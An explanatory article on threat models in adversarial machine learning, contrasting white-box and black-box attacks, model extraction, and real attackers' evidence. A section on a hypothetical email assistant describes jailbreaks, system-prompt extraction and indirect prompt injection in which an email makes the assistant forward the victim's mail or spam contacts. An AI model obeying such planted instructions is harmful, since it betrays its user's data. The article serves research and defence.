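# Black-box attacks on deployed generative AI and white-box research: how the threat models differ

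## How an attack is described by what the attacker knows and can do

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. These systems include spam filters, image classifiers and generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. The best-known generative systems are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An attack may make a car's camera system read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, or get a chatbot to write something its provider trained it to refuse. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted over 11,000 papers on the subject on the preprint server arXiv between 2021 and July 2024.

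Security researchers use a threat model to describe an attacker's goals, knowledge, abilities and resources. Much of the early research studied an attacker who had a complete copy of the model, but most people who might attack a commercial chatbot can only type prompts and read the replies. A result from one of these settings may not hold in the other, so readers learn little from a report that somebody "broke" a model unless they know what the attacker started with.

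The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues in March 2025 to give the field a common vocabulary. NIST (2026) released a draft successor on 9 November 2026, open for comment until 18 December. It focuses on agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions as well as produce text. The draft still sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, so the 2025 taxonomy remains a fair guide.

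### What goes into a threat model

Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals into four categories. An attacker may want to stop other people from using a system (an availability breakdown), make it produce wrong or slanted output (an integrity violation), or get at restricted information (a privacy compromise). These three are old categories in computer security, except that "privacy" here also covers what security engineers usually call confidentiality, including the secrecy of a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. For generative AI the taxonomy adds misuse enablement, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on how a system is used. This category wasn't needed for earlier systems such as spam filters, which have no forbidden output.

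Capability describes what the attacker can access or change. An attacker with query access can send inputs, called queries, to the system and receive its outputs. One with resource control can alter documents, web pages or messages that the model will read later. An attacker with training-data control can insert examples into the model's training data, and one with model control can change the model's weights.

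An attacker's knowledge is listed separately from their capability, and an attacker can have one without the other. Some providers sell fine-tuning, which is extra training on a customer's own examples, through an online service. A customer who uses it changes the model's weights without seeing them. Anyone can download an open-weight model and inspect all its weights, but this gives them no control over the copy running on a company's servers.

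The NIST taxonomy has no heading for the resources an attack requires. It comes closest when it discusses attacks on classifiers, where it notes that an attacker who can only send queries mainly struggles to keep their number down, and that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000. This gap matters for research on commercial products, because a thousand queries sent to a company cost money and may trigger account-level monitoring, which examines a customer's queries together instead of one at a time, while the same queries to a model on one's own computer cost almost nothing and nobody else sees them. The resources to count also include computing power and skilled labour. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on language models' safety training, observe that rewording whole prompts takes fewer queries and less computing than searching for an effective input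 token by token (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Methods that rely on optimisation or use other language models as helpers bring their own expenses.

### Levels of access

White-box access means that the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients through it. A gradient shows how each small change to an input would change the model's output, so the attacker does not need to guess which change to try next. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see what the system returns. A grey-box attacker sees more than the final output, such as the probability that the model gave to each candidate token, but does not have the weights.

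Researchers use these terms more loosely than defined here. Vassilev and colleagues define white-box as full knowledge of the system, including its training data. Many attacks on open-weight models would not meet that definition, because few developers of large models publish details of their training data. Vassilev and colleagues reserve "gray-box" for partial inside knowledge, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its parameters, and treat token probabilities as a richer form of query access. Their scheme therefore classes attacks that use a classifier's confidence scores as black-box, along with attacks that use only its final label. Xu and colleagues also list as black-box some attacks from a class that exploits signals such as log outputs or classifier scores.

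Two papers that both say "black-box" can thus assume very different attackers. The table separates them by what comes back from a query.

| Access | What the attacker has or sees | What the attacker can do with it | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The weights and every intermediate calculation | Compute exact gradients, with no queries to a provider | Anyone who downloads an open-weight model |
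| Grey-box, class scores (often called black-box) | A number for each label that a classifier might assign | Estimate the gradient from many queries | A customer of an image-classification service that reports confidence |
| Grey-box, token probabilities (often called black-box) | The likelihood of candidate next tokens | Measure whether a change brought a wanted answer closer, even when the model still refuses | A software developer whose provider returns probabilities |
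| Black-box, text only | The finished answer | Read the answer, reword the input and try again | A chatbot subscriber |
| Black-box, blocked or not | A yes or a no | Learn one bit from each query | A user who meets a filter that returns only an error |

The differences between the lower rows are large in practice. Suppose an image classifier is 91 per cent confident in the correct label, and the attacker alters a few pixels. If the service reports scores and the figure drops to 88, the attacker learns that the alteration helped and can build on it. If it reports only the label, the attacker learns nothing until the label changes. Text from a chatbot falls between these cases. A refusal that includes reasons, or a partly compliant answer, offers some guidance, while a block with no explanation offers hardly any. The attacker may not know which part of the system blocked the request, because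 many products include a content filter, a separate classifier that checks inputs or outputs and can block them.

Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interfaces that a system offers for normal use. They justify white-box analysis as a way to test against the worst-case adversary and evaluate defences. On this view, black-box studies test what a customer could do today, while white-box studies test how badly the model could fail. Researchers disagree about which level of access a security test should assume.

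### A model, an interface and a product

A model by itself is a set of weights and the code that runs them, without customers, logs or rules about who may use it. A language model takes in text and computes probabilities for the next token. Its developer can publish the weights, or keep them and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send inputs to the developer's servers and receive outputs. Some APIs let the customer adjust the randomness of the output, make chosen tokens more or less likely, and see token probabilities, while others return only text. Vassilev and colleagues list restricting these options as a possible defence, with the drawback that honest customers lose them too.

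A deployed application is the product people use, including the model and its filters, tools, data connections and account rules. Its designer usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's input. The application may also fetch documents, run code or keep a memory between sessions. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) treats these additions as new openings for an attacker. Often one company trains the model and another builds the application.

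An attack that works on the bare model can fail on the product because a filter catches it or the provider closes the account. Other attacks work only on the product. For example, an attacker can't make a model leak emails from a user's inbox until someone connects the model to that inbox. This distinction matters most for attacks on products, and Microsoft has its own scheme for describing them.

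Most of these applications share a weakness, which is that the language model receives instructions and data in the same stream of text. The system prompt, the user's request and the contents of a fetched web page arrive together, with no separate channel to mark which parts are instructions to follow. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs commands that someone has entered in place of ordinary data.

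### Three attackers and one email assistant

A hypothetical firm sells an email assistant that runs on an open-weight model. The assistant reads the subscriber's inbox, summarises messages, drafts replies and can forward mail. A content filter checks what the subscriber types and what the assistant writes back.

The subscriber is the most obvious attacker. He might want a convincing fraudulent letter, which the firm has configured the assistant to refuse to write. To get it, he needs a jailbreak, which is an input that makes a model produce what its provider trained or configured it to refuse. He sees every answer and can try again immediately. But each attempt goes through the filter and is recorded under his paid account, where the firm can review the whole series.

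The attacker might instead want information about the system. Model extraction means learning a model's parameters or copying its behaviour from its outputs, and related attacks recover passages of training data or the hidden system prompt. In this case he would have little reason to extract the parameters, which he could download, but he might still want the firm's system prompt.

An outside sender has no account and never types anything to the assistant. She sends the subscriber an email, and the assistant reads it. In this case the subscriber is the victim rather than the attacker. If the email contains instructions meant for the assistant, this is an indirect prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in content that an AI application reads for its user. The email examples given by Vassilev and colleagues include a message that makes the assistant forward some of the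 victim's mail to the attacker, and one that makes it send similar malicious messages to everyone in the victim's address book.

The sender's position in the table is odd. Unless the attack succeeds or the assistant replies to her, she sees nothing at all, which is less than the bottom row allows. Nor can she retry freely, since every attempt leaves an email in the inbox of someone who may notice it. On the other hand, a filter that checks only what the subscriber types will never examine her message on the way in. (If she also buys a subscription, she can study how the product behaves on her own mail, and she becomes a much better-informed attacker.)

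An attacker who has downloaded the weights has white-box access to the model and can compute gradients for as long as the hardware allows, with no provider watching. The system prompt, the filter and the connection to the inbox remain on the firm's servers, so an input prepared offline still has to reach them through a subscriber's account or an email. The attack is therefore white-box with respect to the model and black-box with respect to the application, and a paper that reports only the access to the model omits the part a subscriber would care about.

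The downloaded copy serves in this case as a surrogate model, one the attacker controls and uses in place of the target to prepare an attack. An attack transfers when it is prepared on one model and succeeds on another model or system. Here the surrogate and the firm's model have the same weights, so the doubt is mainly about whether the attack will work against the filter and the rest of the product. If the firm had built on a model with secret weights, the attacker would need some other model as a surrogate, and the attack might not transfer. Vassilev and colleagues describe two ways to obtain a surrogate. The attacker can train a substitute on the target's responses, or train several models without querying the target and prepare the attack against all of them. Xu and colleagues give black-box access with a surrogate its own symbol in their table of methods, which seems right because such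 an attacker has gradients, though for the surrogate rather than the target.

### What counts as success

Xu and colleagues define a successful jailbreak in symbols. The attacker starts from a harmful request P, which the model M would normally refuse, and applies a transformation T to it. The response is then

R = M(T(P)).

The attack succeeds if a judge, given the response R and the original request P, returns "true", meaning that R fulfils the harmful intent of P. The judge does not receive the rewritten request T(P), because the rewriting may have disguised what the attacker was asking for.

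The attack success rate is the share of attempts that a stated judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a fixed rule or another language model, and the choice can change the rate considerably. A lenient judge counts any answer that isn't a refusal, while a strict one counts only answers that would help a wrongdoer. The rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker's budget allows. If an attack works on 10 per cent of attempts, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Whether an attacker can make ten attempts depends on the account rules, which is another reason to include the budget in the threat model.

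Attacks also differ in whether the attacker knew about the defence. An adaptive attack is designed with that knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues note that the field has a history of publishing defences that held up against fairly weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones, so a low success rate for attacks that predate a defence is poor evidence that the defence works. They treat knowledge of the defence as part of the white-box setting, but an attacker can have it without having the weights. For example, someone who has read a company's public description of its filter can design an attack to get past it.

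## 2013 to 2017: attacks computed with full access to the model

Research on adversarial machine learning began with spam filters. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) traces it to papers from 2004 and 2005, when spammers were already disguising telltale words and padding their messages with innocent ones. Those early methods worked only on simple classifiers. From 2013, researchers could compute an attack on almost any model whose gradient they could calculate, but calculating the gradient usually required the model itself.

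Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, attacked programs that detect malware in PDF files. The programs count each structural keyword in a file and compute a score from the counts, with a positive score meaning "malicious". The attacker starts with a malicious file and repeatedly makes the change that lowers the score fastest according to the gradient, while staying within a fixed distance of the original. The attacker could only add keywords, because deleting parts of a PDF tends to corrupt it. Against a linear support vector machine, which multiplies each count by a weight and adds up the results, 5 to 10 additions were nearly always enough to evade detection. The team had trained the detectors themselves, so no provider was involved.

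They also tested an attacker who knew the type of classifier and the features it used, but not its weights. The attacker collected 100 files, had the target label them, trained a surrogate model on those labels and computed the attack on the surrogate. The success rate was only slightly lower than with full access. Biggio and Roli point out in *Wild Patterns* (2017), their history of the field, that a surrogate also helps against models that have no gradient to follow, such as decision trees.

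In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) studied deep neural networks, which had recently become good at recognising images. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. They found such a change for every image they tried on every network they studied, and it was usually hard to see. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Random noise was far less effective. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, computed changes with an average size of about 0.06 (on a scale where a pixel runs from 0 to 1) reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51 per cent.

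Some of these examples transferred to other models. Images computed on one network fooled a smaller one 20.3 per cent of the time, and images computed on the smaller one fooled the larger 6.6 per cent of the time. Random noise of greater magnitude fooled neither. Across all pairs of models Szegedy and colleagues tested, the rate ranged from 2 to 87 per cent. Transfer was thus unreliable from the start, though attackers without the target's weights would later depend on it.

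### Why small changes add up

The search used by Szegedy and colleagues was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single calculation, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original input, y its correct label and θ the model's weights. J is the cost, which measures how wrong the model's answer is, and ∇ₓ J is its gradient with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the sign of each component of the gradient, and ε sets the size of the step. Every pixel therefore changes by the same small amount, in the direction that increases the cost.

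A linear classifier shows why this works. Suppose it takes 1,000 numbers as input, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total is above zero. One example scores 0.8, and the attacker may change each number by at most 0.1. He can see the weights, so he lowers every number that has a positive weight and raises every number that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Together, the 1,000 changes lower it by 1.0, from 0.8 to −0.2, and the answer changes to "no".

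If he chose up or down at random instead, most of the changes would cancel out. The score would typically move by 0.001 × √1,000, or about 0.03, and he would need a shift about 25 times larger to change the answer. Knowing the weights helps more as the number of inputs increases, because the combined effect of chosen changes grows in proportion to that number, while that of random changes grows only with its square root.

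An attacker who can see the score but not the weights can find the right direction by changing one input at a time. This takes one query per input plus one for the starting score, or 1,001 queries in this example, while the white-box attacker sends none.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the formula on their own models. They set ε at 0.25, which visibly changes MNIST digits but leaves them readable to people. A simple linear classifier got 99.9 per cent of the altered digits wrong. A neural network got 89.4 per cent wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in those wrong answers. They also found that adversarial training, a defence that adds such examples to the training data, cut a similar network's error rate on altered digits from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent.

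They believed that the linear example also explained neural networks, because designers make these networks behave almost linearly so that they are easy to train. Later measurements contradict this. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its altered version lie on different linear pieces of the network, and that the network is less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The formula works whether or not the explanation is correct, but it needs inputs that can change by small amounts, as pixels can. Words can't be changed this way, which became an obstacle for gradient attacks on language models.

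### The argument for assuming full access

Few attackers have a company's weights, but *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that defences should still be tested against attackers who do. It cites Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that designers should assume the attacker knows how the system works and rely only on a small secret, such as a key. The secret should be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. A large model's weights are a poor secret by this standard, because replacing them means retraining the model.

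A white-box attacker can also run any black-box attack by querying his own copy of the model. A defence that withstands the strongest white-box attack therefore withstands all others, including black-box ones. Surviving black-box attacks does not show that a defence would survive white-box ones.

This argument is valid if the test and the real attack have the same target, the real attacker has no routes that the tester lacks, and the tester's search finds the strongest attack.

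Carlini and colleagues want testers to attack the full defence from end to end, because attacking a bare classifier reveals little about a service that cleans up or filters images before classifying them.

Extra routes are attacks that were ruled out of the test. Most image research lets the attacker make only small changes to pixels. A classifier that withstands these may still fail when somebody rotates the picture or tampers with the training data. Knowing every weight doesn't help a tester who isn't allowed to try what a real attacker would do. Carlini and colleagues accept that the small-change threat model is a poor match for real threats, but they defend it as a minimum because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail against an attacker with fewer restrictions.

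The search has caused the most trouble in practice. Testers usually cannot calculate the worst possible input for a large network, so they run the best attacks they have and hope that no stronger one exists. Some defences defeat those attacks only by making the gradient useless for finding the network's weak points, which are still there. This is called gradient masking. Biggio and colleagues saw something similar in 2013. Their neural networks seemed much tougher than their other classifiers because the gradient was almost zero for most malicious files, which stalled the attack. The attack started to work when they added a term that pulled each file towards typical legitimate ones.

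*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) used surrogate attacks to show that two defences were hiding the gradient. One was defensive distillation, a training method that flattens the gradient around the training examples. It stopped the fast gradient sign method when run directly on the defended network, but not when the attack was computed on an undefended surrogate and transferred. The other was adversarial training with input changes of 0.15. With changes of 0.3, the direct white-box attack fooled the network 10.12 per cent of the time and the surrogate attack 38.54 per cent. Training with changes of 0.3 cut both rates to about 1 per cent, so the stronger training did more than hide the gradient.

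*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood et al., 2020) concludes from such cases that white-box robustness does not automatically mean black-box robustness. The paper reports adaptive black-box attacks on nine published defences, seven of which improved security by less than 25 per cent over an undefended network. This is a good reason to run both kinds of test, but it does not refute the argument from white-box to black-box robustness, since a tester with the weights could also have trained a surrogate. Carlini and colleagues treat a black-box attack that beats a white-box one as strong evidence of gradient masking. For image classifiers, then, the strength of the argument depends mostly on the tester's effort. Whether its three conditions hold for language models became a separate dispute in 2025 and 2026.

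### The first attacks on hosted services

In 2016 two groups studied companies that trained and hosted models for their customers. A customer uploaded examples, the company trained a model on them, and the customer queried it over the internet without seeing its weights.

Papernot and colleagues wanted to make such a model misread altered images, using only the labels it returned. They had MetaMind, a company that sold deep learning through an API, train a digit recogniser on MNIST. Acting as outsiders, they sent the service images and trained a surrogate model on the labels that came back. They then altered digits by applying the fast gradient sign method to the surrogate, and submitted them to the service. Surrogates trained on random-noise queries learned nothing, so the team started from a few real digits and used the surrogate's gradient to generate more informative variations.

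The surrogates were poor copies. MetaMind's model was 94.97 per cent accurate, while a surrogate that started from 100 digits the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad reached only 67 per cent. MetaMind's model still misread 78.72 per cent of the images prepared using that surrogate, and 84.24 per cent when the surrogate started from 150 MNIST test images instead. An attacker apparently doesn't need a good copy of the whole model, only one that makes similar errors. The follow-up paper *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extended the attack to services from Amazon and Google, where the researchers did not know in advance what kind of model they faced.

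Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, wanted the model itself. Most services they examined returned precise confidence values along with the label, and for some models these give the parameters away. Logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no predictions, computes its confidence as

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β)),

where w is the list of weights and β a constant. Anyone who knows x and f(x) can undo the exponential and is left with a linear equation in w and β. A model with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 suitable queries are both necessary and enough to recover it exactly. For the classifier in the linear example this is again 1,001. The models that Tramèr and colleagues tested were smaller and needed 41 queries on average. Decision trees give no such equations, so they used the confidence values to tell one branch of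 the tree from another and mapped it branch by branch.

| Attack | Target | What the attackers used | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | Neural network at MetaMind | Labels | 6,400, starting from 100 hand-drawn digits | 78.72% of altered digits misread |
| Papernot and colleagues | Digit classifier at Amazon | Labels, ignoring the scores | 800 | 96.19% misread |
| Papernot and colleagues | Digit classifier at Google | Labels | 800 | 88.94% misread |
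| Tramèr and colleagues | Logistic regression models at Amazon | Confidence values | 278 to 1,485, for $0.03 to $0.15 | Copies agreed with the originals on every tested input |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Decision trees at BigML | Confidence values and other details in the response | 1,150 to 4,013 | Copies agreed on every tested input |

A service can respond by returning only labels, but Tramèr and colleagues found that the attack still works with more queries. Recovering the same kind of yes-or-no model took them about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as without this defence, though 827 were enough for a copy that agreed with the original more than 99 per cent of the time.

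A copy also gives the attacker white-box access, or something close to it. Earlier researchers had reconstructed recognisable faces from a face-recognition model's training data, using about 20,600 queries per person, or about 800,000 for all 40 people in the data. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to make an approximate copy of such a model, then reconstructed all 40 faces on their own computer, where no provider could count the attempts.

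Both groups attacked only models they had trained in their own accounts, and both told the companies, Tramèr and colleagues in February 2016. Their results show that these interfaces gave away enough information for the attacks to work, but are much weaker evidence about whether a company would have noticed a stranger attacking another customer's model. Papernot and colleagues argued that several cooperating users could divide the queries among themselves and remain hard to detect, but this was a prediction. Neither group had attacked a model that a provider had built for its own product. Ilyas and colleagues draw this distinction in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), where they attacked Google Cloud Vision, which Google had trained on large amounts of its own data and sold ready to use.

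### What query-based attacks added

Ilyas and colleagues were among the researchers who attacked models without a surrogate. In a query-based attack, the attacker sends slightly altered versions of one image and uses each answer to choose the next change. Estimating the gradient from scores at one query per input takes about 150,000 queries for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, so more efficient methods change many pixels at once and accept a rough estimate. If the service returns only labels, the attacker can search along the boundary between two classes. Carlini and colleagues say that one such method, the Boundary Attack of 2017, often finds changes as small as those of the best white-box attacks, but needs many more queries.

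These attacks removed the need for transfer and for data like the target's. They also gave defenders a practical test for gradient masking, because they don't use the model's gradient. But in 2019 they did badly against models that add randomness to their answers, since the attacker can't tell a real improvement from noise.

*SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 164 attacks on image classifiers. ("SoK" stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a label that security researchers give to surveys.) It found that researchers had concentrated on a few convenient threat models and neglected some of the most likely ones. Many commercial services return scores for only their top few labels, yet just one of the 164 attacks, by Ilyas and colleagues, was explicitly designed for that case. Suya and colleagues adapted a stronger attack to it, but in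 most cases the adapted attack still did worse than one that used only the label. Researchers had evidently not worked out how to use partial scores. Doing so could make a large difference, because with 10,000 queries the best label-only attack succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, while attacks that saw every score almost always succeeded.

Many papers also made the convenient assumption that the attacker had examples from the same source as the target's training data, or a surrogate model trained on such examples. A real attacker is more likely to have many images that are only somewhat similar to the training data, and Suya and colleagues found no attack designed for this situation.

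Suya and colleagues also found unfair comparisons. One paper reported that its new attack, which used four surrogate models, averaged 1,242 queries, compared with 2,317 for an older attack that used none. When they gave the older attack the same four surrogates, its average fell to 117. The apparent improvement came from the extra access, which a clear statement of the threat model would have revealed.

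Suya and colleagues also criticised how researchers compared transfer attacks, usually after a fixed number of computing steps. A real attacker would keep going for as long as it helped. When they let one method run longer, its success rate rose from under 20 per cent to nearly 80, and it still took less time than a slower method needed for the standard 40 steps. An attacker can't easily tell when to stop, because the altered images fooled the surrogates almost immediately while their success against the target kept rising. Many papers had also chosen easy tests, in which any error by an undefended model counted as a success and nearly every method scored close to 100 per cent. When Suya and colleagues halved the permitted change to each pixel, some methods fell below 60 per cent.

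Several of these faults make attackers look weaker than they are, while the generous assumptions about data make them look stronger, so the published success rates can be too low or too high. Suya and colleagues recommend comparing attacks by what they achieve with the same amount of time and computing, and reporting both the number of queries and the time spent on the attacker's own machine.

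## 2018 to mid-2023: evidence about what real attackers did

By 2018 researchers could fool image classifiers in many ways, but they had little evidence that criminals used any of them. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) tried to relate the attacks to real threats, and objected that the usual way of measuring an attacker's changes to an input was impractical. Researchers usually called a network robust if it correctly classified a certain share of altered test images. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) said it was unclear how that standard applied to deployed systems, whose attackers also had other methods.

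Companies were not preparing for these attacks. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues surveyed 28 companies for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020) and found that most participants did not know how to respond. Participants worried most about poisoning, or tampering with a model's training data. The consultancy Gartner predicted in 2020 that about 30 per cent of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial examples by 2022.

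Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, compared the research with what companies had seen. The six authors came from universities, security firms and Meta. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. The term "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. In a talk about the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues said they had found no evidence of a real incident involving adversarial examples or gradients.

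### Phishing pages that a detector could not classify

They then asked a security company for records from its commercial phishing detector. A phishing page imitates a real company's website to steal passwords. The detector combines several image classifiers, which do jobs such as recognising logos and finding input boxes. It scores each page and uses the score to block or allow it, but human analysts check uncertain cases. A phisher has very limited access to this system. To learn the result for a page, he would have to buy the company's product, open the page himself and wait to see whether the company eventually blocked it.

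The detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages in July 2022. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at the 40 websites that phishers imitated most and found 9,174 uncertain cases. Two of them independently examined screenshots for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had 100 candidates, after about 4,600 screenshots. The other screenshots were unlike anything in the training data, for example because a genuine company had a new logo.

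The 100 candidate pages used simple tricks. Twenty-five changed the style of the company's name, 23 blurred its logo, 20 cropped parts of the page and 16 left the name out. Some pages used more than one trick. Phishers have used methods like these against text-recognition software for decades, and none of them requires a gradient. The tricks worked to some degree, since the detector had not confidently identified these pages as phishing.

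This is good evidence that real attackers try to evade image classifiers and that crude methods can help them. It is weaker evidence about how often attackers use gradients, because the sample contains only uncertain cases. A fully successful gradient attack would give a page a confident "harmless" score, and the analysts would never have seen that page. It is also hard to tell a computed change from a lucky guess by looking at a screenshot. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that only the attacker could settle the matter for certain. Their conclusion rests partly on the economic argument that an attacker who can succeed by blurring a logo has little reason to try anything more complicated.

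### Facebook's layered spam defence

Facebook's spam detection system has four layers, according to Apruzzese and colleagues, and a spammer has to get through all of them. In most research on spam, the spammer faces only one classifier and learns immediately whether a post has passed.

The automation layer detects bots and scripts. It blocks attackers who send many queries in a short time, which rules out many query-based attacks in the research literature. The access layer checks whether an account obtained its permission to post legitimately, since most abuse comes from fake or stolen accounts. The activity layer checks how an account behaves, including how fast it acts and whom it contacts. Only the application layer examines the content of a post for things such as nudity or hate speech, and this is where Facebook uses the kind of deep neural network that researchers usually attack.

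Blocked spammers usually cannot tell which layer caught them. The layers also share information, so an account that looks slightly suspicious may get a lower posting limit. Facebook may remove a post, ban the account, show a CAPTCHA, or do nothing for a while, and the same post may get different responses at different times. Apruzzese and colleagues call a system "invisible" when ordinary users may not know whether it has reacted to them, or why. An attack that needs a clear answer to every query is hard to carry out against such a system.

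One of the paper's reviewers objected that a malicious user who uploads an image does much the same thing as millions of honest users. Apruzzese and colleagues replied that professional spam pays very little per post, so spammers have to post a lot, usually with automation, which makes them easier to notice. Someone who posts rarely and imitates a normal user is harder to detect, but will seldom earn enough to justify the effort. The reply is convincing for spam, but it would not cover an attacker who needs to succeed only once, such as someone who wants a single piece of forbidden information.

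The account is based on the company's own experience and gives no figures for how much each layer stops. But it shows that an attacker with the content classifier's weights would still know almost nothing about the other three layers.

### A contest won with 320 queries

Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by counting its queries. Apruzzese and colleagues tested this measure on data from a contest that security companies organised in August and September 2021. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to alter the code to evade seven detectors without changing how the pages looked in a browser. The detectors returned a probability that a page was phishing, and anything below 0.1 counted as an evasion. Contestants knew nothing about how the detectors worked, but these scores gave them much more feedback than phishers got from the commercial detector. Teams could submit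 as often as they liked over 42 days, and the organisers ranked them by evasions and then by how few queries they had used.

Four teams evaded every detector with every page.

| Place | Queries | First and last submission | What is known about the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Day 31 to day 42 | Two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, using expert knowledge of web pages |
| 2 | 343 | Day 31 to day 41 | Method unpublished |
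| 3 | 608 | Day 5 to day 12 | One person, using expert knowledge of web pages |
| 4 | 9,982 | Day 17 to day 42 | Probably automated |

Submitting all ten pages to all seven detectors takes 70 queries, so the winners used the equivalent of fewer than five complete submissions. The person in third place used nearly twice as many queries, but he had finished by day 12, while two members of the winning team took until the last day.

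The measure leaves out labour, which could cost far more than the queries. Suppose, for illustration, that a query costs one cent and a day of skilled work costs $400. The winners' queries would cost $3.20, the third-placed contestant's $6.08, and the fourth team's 9,982 queries about $100, or a quarter of one day's pay. The winners' labour would cost up to $33,600 for two people over 42 days, and the third-placed contestant's up to $4,800 for 12 days. Nobody recorded the hours they worked. If they worked only between their first and last submissions, the totals are 24 days of labour for the winners and 8 for the third-placed contestant, still a threefold difference.

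The scoring also affected how the teams worked. After day 12, the public leaderboard showed that teams had to beat 608 queries. The Kaspersky team said it had first considered copying the detectors, a form of model extraction that needs many queries, but dropped the idea when it saw how few the leader had used. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt parts of this account because the dates don't fit, but they think the winners might have chosen the copying method if the leaderboard had been hidden. Criminals aren't ranked by how few queries they use. If queries are cheap and nobody is monitoring them, a criminal may well prefer to send thousands rather than work out how to use fewer, but against something like Facebook's automation layer, each extra query increases his chance of being caught.

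The winning attackers in a 2020 contest on disguising malware also used simple, known techniques, and they got all 50 of their samples past every detector. The winning defence combined machine learning with older techniques and a layer meant to catch attackers who probed it with queries. It stopped 77 per cent of the submitted malware overall.

### Costs missing from the research

Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed the papers from the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of 1,549 papers, 88 presented attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Among those, 89 per cent covered only deep learning, and 63 per cent included experiments on images. Only 5 per cent covered malware, phishing or network intrusion, where attackers are a daily problem. About 20 per cent included experiments on real systems, none of which was invisible in the sense that Facebook's is.

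Of the 88 papers, 57 per cent measured some kind of cost, such as the number of queries or the accuracy lost to a defence, and 27 per cent did not mention cost at all. Only three gave the cost of an attack in money. One priced the light projectors used to fool an object detector, some of which sold for a few hundred dollars. The other two calculated that a provider would charge a few dollars for the queries. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, none of the papers measured human effort. The share of papers that measured any cost rose from under 30 per cent in 2019 to over 60 per cent in the following two years, while the share that worked on images fell from over 75 per cent in 2019 to about half in 2021.

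In a July 2022 online discussion that the paper reproduces, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, explained why his team did not prioritise adversarial examples. He said criminals spend less on computing the altered file than on building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no common feature for defenders to recognise. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if someone used them on a large scale. Battista Biggio, who had led the 2013 work on evading PDF malware detectors, answered that researchers wanted to show that some detector designs were much less secure than others, and had never claimed to defeat a complete commercial product. Apruzzese and colleagues think both men were right, because Berlin was talking about large-scale attacks and many researchers assume a more subtle attacker.

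"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" makes two main proposals for threat models. The first is that a paper should describe what the attacker wants, knows and can do with respect to every component of a system, including the steps before and after the model. This includes exactly what output the attacker sees and whether "access" means reading, changing or only querying. The second is to drop the terms "white-box" and "black-box", which researchers use inconsistently, and state instead whether the attacker has perfect, limited or no knowledge of each named component.

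The other proposal is to include costs for both the attacker and the defender. The analyst first estimates how likely an attack is by comparing the attacker's potential gain with the cost of the attack. Combining that likelihood with the damage gives the risk, and a defence is worth building if the risk justifies its cost. The attacker's costs should include time and expertise. As a rough measure, Apruzzese and colleagues suggest estimating how long it took to write the attack's code, for instance from the dated record of changes to it.

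Existing defences also come at a high cost, as *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) points out. And the company that would have to pay for a defence may not be the one the attack harms. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of criminals who evade a malware detector and hold a customer's files to ransom. The customer may lose the whole ransom, while the detector's maker, protected by its contract, loses very little. A defence can therefore be worthwhile for society but a poor investment for the only firm able to build it.

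### What outsiders could reach

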